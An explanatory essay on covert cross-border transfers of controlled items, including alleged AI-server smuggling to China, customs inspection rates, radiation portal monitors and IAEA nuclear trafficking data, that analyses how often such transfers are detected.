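# Covert transfers of controlled items across borders, and the limits of export controls

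## What is a covert transfer, and where along its route can it be noticed?

A covert transfer moves a controlled item across a border while hiding from the authorities what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. Both governments and private traders have done this, with goods as different as centrifuge parts and computers. The main legal barrier is the export control, a rule that requires a government licence to send a listed item to certain places or users, or for certain uses.

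A recent American prosecution shows how ordinary such a transfer can look. In January 2024 Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles called Earthmade, allegedly ordered 27 servers from a US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. The servers contained H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American firm Nvidia and used to train and run large AI models. They travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The United States requires a licence to send such machines to China but not to Malaysia (Los Angeles Times, *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*). Prosecutors say that in March 2024 one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to a buyer in China (MyNewsLA, *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case*, 2026). Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, two and a half years after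 that email. The charges are unproven and cover more than $300 million of export-controlled equipment in total (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

The servers are dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers and enforces the controls on such goods, notes that people also use the term loosely for everything under its regulations, including purely commercial goods and some munitions. The end user is the person or body that finally holds and uses an item. BIS excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries from its definition, so a shipping company in Kuala Lumpur cannot be the end user of a server, even if the paperwork suggests it is. Diversion means sending an item to a user or country other than the one declared when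 it was sold.

Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country, is a normal and mostly lawful part of trade. It becomes a means of diversion when the papers list the third country as the final destination but the goods travel on. A front company is a firm that buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's programme to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that he had bought mainly through such firms, some of them in Japan and Singapore. They charged him commissions of 15 to 25 per cent, according to the physicist David Albright's *Preventing Illegal Exports* (2001).

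Governments have used international bodies to agree on many of the items on their control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, with 48 participating governments, keeps guidelines for exports of nuclear material and equipment and, since 1992, of dual-use goods that could help a weapons programme. Members of the Australia Group have agreed to control dual-use chemicals that can serve as weapons precursors, certain micro-organisms and related equipment, according to the US Export Administration Regulations' *Definitions of Terms* (2001). The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 states, covers conventional arms and a broad list of dual-use goods that includes electronics and computers. United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges UN member states to maintain effective export, transit and transshipment controls on goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States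 carry out this duty through national systems, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Adherence*.

None of these bodies has customs officers or can grant or refuse a licence; only states do that. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is voluntary and takes no collective decisions on exports. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* recounts that Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 of the group's 34 members had declared that the shipment would contradict Russia's commitments. Under Wassenaar, one member may approve a sale that another has just refused, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contrasts with the stricter practice of its Cold War predecessor. The international arrangements hardly mattered for the 27 servers, because neither Malaysia nor China participates in Wassenaar, and resolution 1540 concerns weapons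 of mass destruction rather than computers in general. The rule at stake was an American one, first imposed in October 2022.

### The points along the route

The seller usually has the first chance to notice a covert transfer, and often the best one. A manufacturer knows what the item is and can ask the customer where it will be installed and who will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for firms that sell AI chips, including a customer who bought no such chips before October 2022, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, the lack of an installation address, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for what it has ordered. The guidance also advises sellers to obtain a signed end-user certificate and, as a best practice, to visit the data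 centre or send an independent auditor.

Apart from the visit, most of this depends on what the customer chooses to write down. Prosecutors allege that Lui and his associates gave manufacturers false papers naming permissible end users. A seller who notices may still be willing to sell. Albright writes that Iraqi officials approached two German companies in 1987 about a foundry, supposedly for tungsten. By the Iraqi negotiator's account, the companies' representatives said openly that they knew the purpose was not peaceful, then submitted a bid.

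The next person who might ask questions is a licensing officer, who sees a transaction only if somebody applies for a licence. Servers declared for Malaysia did not need one. If the allegations are right, the false destination therefore kept the licensing office out of the transaction, which was more useful to the smugglers than deceiving it. When somebody does apply, the officer can compare the application with intelligence and with refusals elsewhere. Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group notify one another when they deny a dual-use export, and the others undertake not to approve the same transfer without first consulting the government that refused it.

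American exporters also file an export declaration, called Electronic Export Information, in a government system, and the carrier issues a bill of lading. BIS counts both as export control documents, alongside licences and licence applications, so the government can hold a record of a shipment even if it required no licence. A single declaration seldom looks wrong, though, and tends to become useful when an investigator compares it with other evidence. In the case of ALX Solutions, another Californian firm, prosecutors reviewed a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones, all to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The declarations alone would not have shown who was paying ALX. The companies that received the shipments allegedly never paid it for the goods, while companies in Hong Kong and China did send it money, including $1 million from one of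 them in January 2024, as Fox News reported from the complaint.

Customs officers at the border can open a crate and check whether the goods match the papers and whether goods of that kind may be exported. They can recognise some items by a signature, a physical trace such as radiation, density, shape or chemical residue. But a search of the 27 servers would probably have achieved nothing. According to prosecutors, the packing list already showed that the machines contained export-controlled GPUs, and the exporter needed no licence to send those to Malaysia. The alleged lie was about where the servers would go next, which officers cannot discover by opening a crate.

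In the transit country, freight forwarders are best placed to notice a covert transfer, because someone has to give them the onward address. Prosecutors say Lui used forwarding companies to move servers from Malaysia and Singapore to China, according to the Los Angeles Times. Local customs officers may also see the papers for the onward shipment, but they enforce their own country's law, which may not restrict the item. American law does restrict it, but American officials have no customs powers in Malaysia.

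Once the goods have supposedly arrived, the exporting government can carry out an end-use check, a visit or enquiry to confirm that an item is where, and used as, its buyer declared. Unlike the paperwork, this tests the declaration directly. It can still fail, as it did in the case of Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, who pleaded guilty in 2026 to conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, among other counts. According to the indictment, summarised in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, he helped to stage dummy servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect machines that were already in China.

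The last chance to notice a covert transfer comes while the item is in use. Operators and technicians know what they are working with, and one of them may talk. Intelligence services can look for the activity that the item supports, and international inspectors can sometimes demand records. These people may learn more about the true end user than anyone earlier on the route, but too late to stop the transfer.

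### Stopped, discovered later, or never discovered

Interdiction means stopping a consignment between the order and its final delivery to the end user. Later discovery means learning of a transfer after it has succeeded, for example from records, informants or inspections. An arrest for smuggling can follow either, so it does not always mean that the authorities caught the goods. Outsiders never learn about some transfers.

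On the prosecutors' account, the transfer of the 27 servers was discovered only after it had happened. The evidence that reporters describe consists of bank records, a purchase order, a packing list and emails, all of which investigators can read long after a shipment. If the email to the Malaysian official was accurate, the buyer had the servers for about two and a half years before Lui's arrest. A conviction might discourage other dealers and close a supply route, but it would not bring back the servers or undo the computing work done on them in the meantime.

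Seizure totals need the same care. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, American authorities seized more than $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash" in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Only the hardware can count as interdicted, and the total does not separate its value from the cash.

The known cases, whether stopped or discovered later, are not a random sample of all cases. If the authorities eventually learn of a fraction *p* of all transfers, and they know of *k*, the best estimate of the total is *k*/*p*. Twenty known cases would fit a total of 25 if *p* were 80 per cent, and a total of 400 if it were 5 per cent. Counting the known cases more carefully cannot show which total is right, because *p* has to come from another source.

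*p* is also unlikely to be the same for every smuggler. An American prosecutor can more easily reach a dealer in California with an American bank account than a network that operates entirely abroad. The historical record of weapons programmes is similarly uneven. Albright wrote in 2001 that, of all the countries that had illicitly sought nuclear weapons, only Iraq had described its purchasing methods in detail. It did so because it had lost a war. The Security Council forced it to dismantle its programme after 1991, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency spent years checking its statements against supplier, trade and intelligence records. Countries that did not face this scrutiny may or may not have used the same methods.

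Some successes of export controls also go unrecorded. A seller who turns away a suspicious customer may tell nobody, and a buyer who gives up before placing an order leaves nothing for a court to examine. A list of known cases can therefore make the controls look more or less effective than they are.

### What a control is meant to achieve

Whether a transfer counts as a failure of a control depends on the control's purpose. One possible aim is to prevent every transfer, in which case a system that stops nine consignments out of ten has failed. This aim makes sense where a single transfer could be enough to do great harm, as with the material for a nuclear bomb or a live culture that the recipient can grow more of.

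Another aim is to limit quantity. In the founding language of the Wassenaar Arrangement, members seek to prevent both unauthorised transfers and "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods. An accumulation takes many items, so a few that evade the controls may not matter much. The BIS advice on AI chips partly reflects the same thinking. A customer with only a residential address is a warning sign when the number of chips exceeds what a person could plausibly use at home, and data centres with more than 10 megawatts of capacity for servers with these chips merit additional scrutiny because of the amount of computing they could offer.

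A control can also aim to make a determined buyer pay more, wait longer or settle for something worse, even if the buyer may get the item in the end. Khan is a rare example of a buyer who put a number on the extra cost, in his case commissions of 15 to 25 per cent. That is a real cost but a small one for a state that wants nuclear weapons, and Pakistan tested them in 1998. Delay is harder to measure than money, and the months or years a programme lost to refused orders and indirect purchases usually have to be inferred.

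If the allegations against Lui are true, the 27 servers are a clear case of export controls failing at prevention. They are little help in judging the controls by quantity, because they make up only about one-fortieth, by value, of what prosecutors think he sent. Judging by delay and cost would require knowing how long the Chinese buyer had waited and what it paid, and the $7.6 million on the purchase order is only the price at the American end.

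## What can customs inspection find, and does the size of an item matter?

The chance that customs officers stop a consignment at the border is *s* × *r*, where *s* is the chance that they select it for inspection and *r* is the chance that they then recognise that something is wrong with it. For most cargo, *s* is low, and it depends far more on paperwork and intelligence than on the size of the item. People who assume that customs catches large items and misses small ones are thinking about *r*.

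### How officers choose and examine cargo

Customs officers start selecting shipments for inspection before the goods leave. Importers of sea cargo to the United States must send their shipment details to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) a day before the cargo reaches the foreign port where a ship will load it. The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation Security* (2025) explains that this timing matters because officers can hardly examine a container once it is on board.

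CBP compares the details with law-enforcement intelligence and runs them through software called the Automated Targeting System. The version for air cargo gives each inbound shipment a risk score. At participating ports abroad, officers scan the riskier containers, or unload and inspect them, before they are loaded onto a ship. In *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation*, Sabatino (2026) told Congress on CBP's behalf that most of the agency's large scanners are in secondary inspection areas, where officers use them on vehicles and shipments already singled out.

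This kind of screening can pick up a sender on a watch list, or a declaration that does not fit the firm that filed it. It is much less likely to catch a false statement that agrees with all the other records. A firm's good reputation is only partial reassurance. Firms in CBP's trusted-trader programme, CTPAT, agree to follow security practices along their supply chains and can expect fewer inspections in return. About 4 per cent of them were involved in at least one security incident between 2020 and 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Enforcement Needs Improvement, Report Finds*, and the incident records were incomplete.

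An imaging system sends X-rays or gamma rays through the container. Dense material absorbs more of them, so the picture shows outlines and differences in density. Officers look for anomalies, such as a compact mass in a load that should be light and even. Sabatino cited a success in Laredo, Texas, where officers found nearly 2,000 pounds of methamphetamine in a truck of decorative items in November 2025. An image cannot show the exact grade of a steel, the export status of a processor, or who is paying. A person also has to interpret it. Defense Daily's *Technology Still Lacking To Automatically Find Threats In Shipping Containers* reported that a CBP official told a House panel that no technology could yet find threats in containers automatically. CBP now plans to have AI do part of this work.

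Officers can learn much more by opening the container. They can count the goods, read labels and serial numbers, and take samples for a laboratory. But opening a container is slow, and an "examination" may cover very little of the load. *Cargo Imports* (1986), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes inspectors who usually checked one or two easily reached packages, often let people from outside the customs service choose them, and usually did not verify the quantity. Practice may well have improved since, but a count of opened containers would still not show how thoroughly officers searched them.

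CBP's dogs can find undeclared passengers, narcotics, currency, prohibited agricultural items and other contraband by smell. Trace detectors analyse tiny amounts of residue from a surface, typically for explosives or drugs. Neither is much help in identifying a controlled computer or machine tool, because smell and residue don't distinguish controlled models from uncontrolled ones. American ports also have radiation portals, but most controlled goods don't emit detectable radiation.

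American law requires physical screening of all cargo carried on passenger aircraft, but the purpose is to find explosives. Manufacturers, warehouses and freight forwarders do the screening themselves under a government programme.

### How much incoming cargo they examine

CBP used its large imaging systems on more than 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025, but Sabatino gave only that combined total. The most recent clear share for sea containers alone is ten years old. According to the Congressional Budget Office summary in beSpacific's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016), about 12 million shipping containers entered US ports each year, and CBP imaged the roughly 5 per cent of seaborne containers that it rated as high risk. If a smuggler's container had been no more likely to be selected than any other, it would have had at least 19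 chances in 20 of getting past the scanners, however conspicuous the item inside.

At land crossings, CBP scanned 2 per cent of passenger vehicles in 2020 and 8 per cent in 2024, and the share of commercial vehicles it scanned rose from 16 to 27 per cent, according to GAO testimony in Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026). CBP was aiming to scan 70 per cent of commercial vehicles on the southwestern border by the end of September 2026.

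It is harder to establish how often officers open the cargo. GAO reported in September 2025 that CBP had not clearly defined or reported its results for inspection rates and for the examination of containers and cargo. One of CBP's targets is to inspect all commercial vehicles and containerised cargo that it designates as high-risk, but this target is hard to interpret until the agency defines "high-risk". GAO also found that just over half of the large scanners met CBP's target of being available 95 per cent of the time in fiscal year 2024.

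National customs services in Europe checked anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent of import declarations, depending on the country, according to a 2021 audit reported in The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*. Officers overrode the risk system's selections 2 per cent of the time in some countries and as much as 60 per cent in others. Online shopping has since added billions of parcels. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* reports that product-compliance checks fell from 203 per million imported items in 2022 to 65 per million in 2025. The number of checks rose from roughly 300,000 to 390,000, but the number of items quadrupled to nearly six billion. These checks concern matters such as product safety, so they are only a rough guide to the chance that an officer would look for a smuggled item.

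### The 2007 scanning law

In 2007 the US Congress tried to end selective inspection. It required every US-bound container to go through both an imaging system and a radiation detector at the foreign port before being loaded onto a ship. The rule was to apply by 1 July 2012. The Department of Homeland Security could postpone it for two years at a time, port by port, if at least two of six conditions held. These conditions include a lack of suitable equipment, too many false alarms and a significant effect on trade, according to the U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers*.

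The department had opposed the law from the start. One obstacle was that the United States had no legal power at the hundreds of ports where the scanning would take place, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*, which covered the first postponement in 2012. GAO had counted 611 ports that shipped 9.8 million containers to the country in fiscal year 2008. The department postponed the rule again in 2014, when the Secretary of Homeland Security called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive" in a letter quoted in The Loadstar's *US port capacity*. It postponed the rule a third time in 2016 but promised to work towards the goal and asked for ideas on how to reach it, according to The Maritime Executive's *The 100 Percent Solution*.

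The Congressional Budget Office estimated that year that scanners at all 453 ports then shipping containers to the United States would cost between $22 billion and $32 billion. Defense Daily's *CBO Estimates Costs Of 100 Percent Overseas Container Scanning* reported that the low end of the office's full range for meeting the mandate was $12 billion over a decade. These estimates excluded the cost of scanning American exports if other governments demanded the same in return. Some host countries and port operators might also refuse, a problem that the Congressional Budget Office's *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* did not resolve.

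The requirement was still in the US Code in 2025, but CBP was still imaging only the containers it selected. If the law had worked as Congress intended, *s* would have risen to 1 for imports by sea, but officers would still have had to interpret about ten million images a year. The law would not have applied to the 27 servers in the Lui case, because they were leaving the country.

### Why exports get less attention

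CBP images some outgoing containers. Its Baltimore office recovered 307 stolen vehicles being shipped abroad in fiscal year 2025, using intelligence and imaging among other methods, according to HSToday's *CBP’s Baltimore Field Office Recovered 307 Stolen Vehicles Being Exported Overseas*. Neither the United States nor the European Union seems to publish an official figure for the share of exports scanned or opened. The DHS Office of Inspector General found no structured programme for outbound inspections at American land borders, though it examined personal vehicles and pedestrians rather than freight.

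The most informative evidence is Canadian and more than ten years old. The Auditor General of Canada's *Controlling Exports at the Border* (2015) estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of the border agency's full-time staff worked solely on exports. The agency received about 787,500 electronic declarations in 2014, and its counter-proliferation unit could not review them all. The agency also received at least 44,000 paper declarations. Officers generally did not compare these with the agency's watch lists, and several exporters on those lists had filed on paper.

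Officers never examined 17 per cent of the shipments that the counter-proliferation unit had picked out as suspicious. In about a third of these missed cases, the local office was told only when the goods were already on board or gone. Exporters had to file only two hours before loading a plane, compared with 48 hours for a ship. At one port, export examinations stopped whenever the responsible officer was on holiday.

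Part of the explanation is legal. Goods entering Canada need the agency's release, whereas exporters can generally ship without its approval, so an outgoing consignment moves unless an officer stops it. Imports also bring in money. CBP collects nearly $600 million a day in duties and taxes, and EU customs duties came to almost €27 billion in 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU Customs Union facts and figures*. Drugs or unsafe goods that get through also harm people in the customs service's own country, while a diverted export usually causes harm abroad.

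Governments can check exports more closely when those exports cost them money. The European Union once paid refunds on certain farm exports and required member states to physically examine the goods covered by at least 5 per cent of the export declarations. The European Court of Auditors found in 2007 that member states had met this quota, but that weak methods made the checks less effective, in some cases significantly.

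Customs officers in many countries have few export rules to enforce. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) reported in *Illicit Trade Networks* that about 120 of the 200 countries and territories they assessed had no export controls in any general sense.

### Attempts to measure detection

Nobody can tell from seizures alone what share of smuggled goods customs finds. CBP credits its large scanners with intercepting 110,000 pounds of narcotics in fiscal year 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) notes that nobody has comprehensive data on the amount that got through. In Canada, 29 per cent of the high-risk shipments chosen by the central unit broke some rule, mostly a minor one, but that figure doesn't cover shipments the unit never suspected.

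One way to measure *r* is to send known items through a checkpoint and count how many the officers find. A CBP division does this covertly to test the agency's imaging equipment, dogs and radiation detectors. It carried out 213 covert tests in fiscal years 2013 to 2018 but left 135 of them out of its overall assessments, according to FreightWaves' *CBP should update internal policies for inspections, GAO says*. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) published only a redacted version of its review of CBP's covert testing. The secrecy is understandable, since smugglers could also use a table of failure rates, but it leaves outsiders without a figure for *r*.

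Inspectors can also examine a random sample thoroughly, regardless of risk scores. The US Department of Agriculture's inspection service, APHIS, does this for plant pests and similar hazards in passenger baggage, mail and cargo, according to its *AQIM Program Summary*. Random sampling gives an estimate of how much forbidden material arrives, and comparing that with what routine inspection finds would give a detection rate. GAO described in 2019 how CBP estimates the proportion of private vehicles at land borders that comply with the law. No equivalent test appears to have been published for controlled items in general cargo.

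### A vial, a machine part, a server and a ship's cargo

Without a measured detection rate, the claim about size can only be checked against particular kinds of item. The table compares four.

| Item | Size | Signature | How plausible a false declaration can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vial of a chemical or biological sample | Fits in a pocket | Little that an image can show; identification usually needs a laboratory | High, since laboratories and hospitals exchange harmless samples all the time |
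| Machine part | From hand-sized to a full crate | Visible shape and density, but the specifications that make it a controlled item may not show | High if the buyer's supposed factory could use one |
| AI server | About that of a large suitcase | Recognisable as computer equipment; the label identifies the model | High, because the description can be accurate and only the end user false |
| Ship's cargo of weapons | Hundreds of tonnes | Unmistakable once someone uncovers it | Low if declared openly; much higher beneath an ordinary bulk cargo |

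Small items do have some advantages. They can travel by post or in low-value parcels, which officers check very little. Canada generally did not require a declaration for exports worth less than $2,000, and its border agency examined no outgoing parcels at one large postal centre. Someone who needs only one vial also takes the risk just once, rather than repeatedly like a buyer who needs thousands of processors.

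But an item's size matters much less if officers don't inspect the shipment. Machinery and other bulky goods often travel in crates outside standard containers, and officers find these crates harder to examine. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reviewed nine seaports that handled crated cargo and found that four examined it only if somebody had flagged it as high-risk.

Stolen cars are a good test, because they are all roughly the same size and easy to see in an image. Canada's central targeting unit for vehicles found about 100 during the audit period. A local unit at a single port, using different analytical methods and some of its own sources, found hundreds a year because its officers were better at choosing which containers to open.

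Officers also cannot tell from shape alone that a car is stolen or that a server is being diverted. An image can reveal a car in a container declared as furniture, but if the exporter declares it as a car, officers have to check its identity against other records to learn that it is stolen. Even that check may fail for a diverted server, because the serial number can be genuine and lawfully recorded when the only lie is about the destination, as alleged in the Lui case.

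### The *Chong Chon Gang*

An example at the other end of the scale is the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean cargo ship that Panama stopped near its canal in July 2013. The ship was returning from Cuba with more than 200,000 bags of sugar, weighing about 10,000 tonnes. Panama's government said it stopped the ship because it suspected drugs were aboard. Searchers found containers of military equipment under the sugar.

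Cuba's foreign ministry acknowledged about 240 tonnes of what it called obsolete defensive weapons, including parts of two anti-aircraft missile systems, two MiG-21 fighter aircraft and 15 aircraft engines. The ministry said North Korea was going to repair the weapons and return them. UN sanctions prohibited such dealings with North Korea, and the UN panel monitoring the sanctions later concluded that the shipment violated them.

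Fighter aircraft are far larger than a vial, but their size did not give them away. The aircraft and the rest of the equipment weighed only a little over 2 per cent as much as the sugar shipped with them, and sugar was a believable cargo from Cuba. A larger ship can carry more ordinary goods to hide illicit ones. Officials searched this ship because they suspected it of carrying a different kind of contraband.

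Size mattered once workers had moved the bags, because anyone could then see that the ship was carrying weapons, without a laboratory or a customer's bank records. A physical search could also expose the false declaration, which left out the military equipment. But without a reason to suspect the ship, Panama could well have let 240 tonnes of weapons through the canal as sugar.

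## How well do radiation detectors find smuggled nuclear material?

Nuclear material is the only kind of controlled item for which governments have built a worldwide network of dedicated border detectors. The main instrument is the radiation portal monitor, a large fixed detector that vehicles, cargo or people pass at a border crossing. CBP aims to screen everything and everyone entering the United States for radiation. The chance of selection, *s*, is therefore close to 1 at a crossing with monitors, whereas it is low for ordinary cargo imaging. Whether smuggled material is found then depends on the chance that officers recognise it, *r*, and on how many crossings have no monitors.

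The United States began installing radiation detectors in late 2002 and had more than 800 at its ports, land crossings, airports and mail facilities by 2008. In 2003 the Department of Energy also started to equip foreign seaports with them. American Scientist's *Detecting Illicit Nuclear Materials* describes that programme as an extra layer of protection against a weapon arriving by container.

### How a portal monitor works

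Radioactive material emits particles or rays that can pass through the wall of a car or container. A portal monitor detects two kinds, gamma rays and neutrons. When one strikes the detecting material, it produces a tiny flash of light, and the monitor counts the flashes. An alarm sounds if the count rises far enough above the natural background.

The monitor cannot identify what set it off. The first generation counted rays without measuring their energies, which differ from one radioactive substance to another. After an alarm, CBP officers therefore send the vehicle to a second inspection area, scan it with a handheld device that can identify the substance, and check the papers. They can release the vehicle if the source is properly documented or fits an innocent explanation. Otherwise, they must ask CBP's laboratory service for guidance, according to GAO's *Border Security* (2006).

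The two most important materials for a bomb are plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Plutonium emits neutrons, which few other materials do, so a neutron alarm has few harmless explanations. Detectors must find HEU mostly by its gamma rays, which are weak. Many also have low energy, so other material easily absorbs them. Some HEU contains traces of another isotope that makes it easier to detect, but officers cannot count on this.

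Unfortunately, highly enriched uranium (HEU) also worries many specialists more than plutonium does. Thomas Cochran and Matthew McKinzie, scientists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, explain why in Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling*. A crude uranium bomb takes much less engineering than a plutonium one, and there is more HEU, held at more places and under weaker guard.

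### Bananas, cat litter and other alarms

Many ordinary goods are slightly radioactive. Cochran and McKinzie list bananas, brazil nuts, potatoes, cat litter, glass and concrete among the cargoes that can hide a weak source or set off an alarm. At some facilities, radiation monitors produced several hundred false alarms a day.

A facility with 300 alarms a day would have about 110,000 a year. Even if one smuggler set off the monitor every year, fewer than one in 100,000 alarms would be caused by a smuggler. Officers can raise the alarm threshold to save time, but then they miss weaker sources, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is a weak source.

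The US government tried to avoid this trade-off with a second generation of monitors that could also measure the radiation's energy and so distinguish cat litter from uranium. It planned to buy hundreds of them, with the hardware alone costing more than $1 billion. The monitors had software problems at the port of New York and New Jersey, and GAO accused officials first of exaggerating what the machines could do and then of overseeing compromised tests. The government had cancelled the programme by 2013, when GAO published lessons from it in *Combating Nuclear Smuggling*.

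### The ABC News shipments

In the summer of 2002, an ABC News team carried a cylinder of depleted uranium by passenger train from Vienna to Istanbul. The cylinder was about the size of a soft-drink can and weighed 6.8 kilograms. The Natural Resources Defense Council had prepared and shielded it. Depleted uranium, which is left over after enrichment removes much of the useful isotope, cannot fuel a bomb, but it is chemically almost identical to highly enriched uranium. The journalists saw no radiation detectors on the way.

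They sent the cylinder from Istanbul on 10 July in a shipping container of decorative goods. At Staten Island in New York, customs officers rated the container as high risk, partly because of where it came from, and screened it more thoroughly, but did not find the uranium. ABC repeated the test a year later with a container from Jakarta, which reached Long Beach, California, on 23 August 2003. Officers again picked out the container, screened it and released it on 2 September. After the broadcast, officers seized the cylinder, and the authorities put Cochran on an air-travel watch list for several months.

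The containers were selected for inspection both times, which makes the failure to detect the uranium more worrying than if officers had let them through without inspection. The Department of Homeland Security objected that depleted uranium was the wrong test material, and that inspectors would have identified and intercepted highly enriched uranium.

In 2008, Cochran and McKinzie responded by calculating the signals from highly enriched uranium (HEU) and depleted uranium at various distances, with and without shielding. They used software from Los Alamos and radiation data from Lawrence Livermore, two American weapons laboratories. Bare HEU gave a stronger signal than bare depleted uranium, which supported the department's point about unshielded material. Even light shielding largely removed the difference, and both signals were weak compared with the natural background. Cochran and McKinzie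 concluded that neither generation of monitor would have found the cylinder if it had been HEU.

The calculation is stronger evidence than the broadcasts, because two misses are a very small sample. If officers could find half of all such shipments, they would still miss two in a row a quarter of the time. The 2002 container also arrived before the department had begun installing portal monitors, so that test involved older equipment. Cochran and McKinzie had helped with the tests and wanted the government to spend more on securing uranium at its source, so they were not neutral. But their method was standard and their data came from the government's own laboratories. As they report it, the department objected publicly without giving supporting evidence.

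### Forged papers at two land crossings

In a different kind of test on 14 December 2005, two teams of GAO investigators drove rental cars into the United States at the same time, one from Canada and one from Mexico, each with radioactive sources in the boot. GAO had chosen a strongly radioactive material common in industry and had bought some of it by telephone in the name of a fictitious company.

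The portal monitors sounded alarms at both crossings, and officers confirmed the radiation with handheld devices. At the Mexican border, the investigators first said they were bringing nothing into the country, and mentioned the sources only after an officer had scanned the car and asked them to open the boot. At both crossings, the investigators then showed a forged bill of lading and a forged Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document. The NRC licenses such materials. The officers did not question either document, and both cars drove on.

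GAO said the cars had carried enough material for two "dirty bombs", which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The NRC disagreed, telling GAO that its threshold for concern was significantly higher. Kutz (2006), in *Border Security*, repeated GAO's position to Congress a few months later. The dispute is about how dangerous the loads were, not about the failure to check the papers. CBP agreed to work with the NRC on a way to verify licences.

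These crossings should not count as evidence that monitors find HEU, because GAO used a material that is much easier to detect. They do show that an alarm is of limited use if the driver has a good explanation. Radiation proves that a radioactive object is present, but thousands of firms and hospitals lawfully own such objects. The officers needed to know whether this company had a licence, which they could not learn from a detector.

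In fiscal years 2006 to 2013, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) ran 144 covert tests of its own operations using nuclear and radiological materials, at 86 of 655 possible locations. Success rates varied by type of facility. The Government Accountability Office's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2014) concluded that the tests gave only a limited assessment of CBP's capabilities.

### What the IAEA database counts

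The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept the Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995, with entries going back to 1993. It covers nuclear and other radioactive material that is outside regulatory control, whether through theft, smuggling, loss or careless disposal. By the end of 2025 it contained 4,626 incidents, which Nuclear Engineering International breaks down by intent:

| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Incidents, 1993–2025 | Share |
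|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 359 | 8% |
| Undetermined | 1,120 | 24% |
| None, or unlikely | 3,147 | 68% |

Only 14 per cent of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the lost and stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may take for their supposed resale or scrap value. States reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of earlier events, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

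States report incidents voluntarily, and in 2025 only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any. The other 111 may have had no incidents, missed them, or chosen not to report them. The total of 359 leaves out smuggling that nobody detected or reported, and the IAEA says it does not know how many sales have succeeded. The total also includes some hoaxes, in which the seller had no radioactive material, so it is not a count of how many times someone smuggled nuclear material.

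In an older edition, the IAEA (2019) counted 12 trafficking incidents with highly enriched uranium (HEU) between 1993 and 2018 and two with plutonium, excluding plutonium in devices such as smoke detectors. Another 18 incidents with HEU had no known connection with trafficking. Some enriched uranium turned up in shipments of scrap metal, most recently in 2014.

The same fact sheet has perhaps the best evidence that portal monitors work. Reports of accidental incidents, such as contaminated scrap crossing a border, rose between 2003 and 2005, as states were installing more monitors at borders and scrapyards. But nobody knows how much the monitors miss, and a rise in finds could also mean that more contaminated goods were in transit. Elena Buglova, who directs the IAEA's nuclear security division, therefore went too far when she said that a rise in contaminated goods in 2024 confirmed "the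 efficiency of the detection infrastructure", as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

### The seizures in Georgia and Moldova

Four cases around the Black Sea are a better guide to how officials catch people with bomb material. They are among the seven most recent cases involving highly enriched uranium (HEU) in an EU Non-Proliferation Consortium paper that covers cases up to December 2013.

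| Case | HEU seized | How officials found it |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2003 | About 180 g | Arrest of a man trying to bring it into the country; a border detector may have played a part |
| Georgia, 2006 | 100 g | Sting by Georgian police and the CIA |
| Georgia, 2010 | 18 g | Sting with an undercover agent as the buyer |
| Moldova, 2011 | Probably grams | Seizure in the capital, which points to police work |

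The man in the 2003 case was Garik Dadaian, an Armenian citizen whom Georgia handed over to Armenia. Eurodialogue's *Georgia Unveils Details of Nuclear Smuggling Case* gives the uranium's weight as 180 grams. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Uranium Smuggling Case*, Georgian authorities said the uranium came from Novosibirsk, a Russian city whose nuclear fuel plant had lost material to theft in the 1990s.

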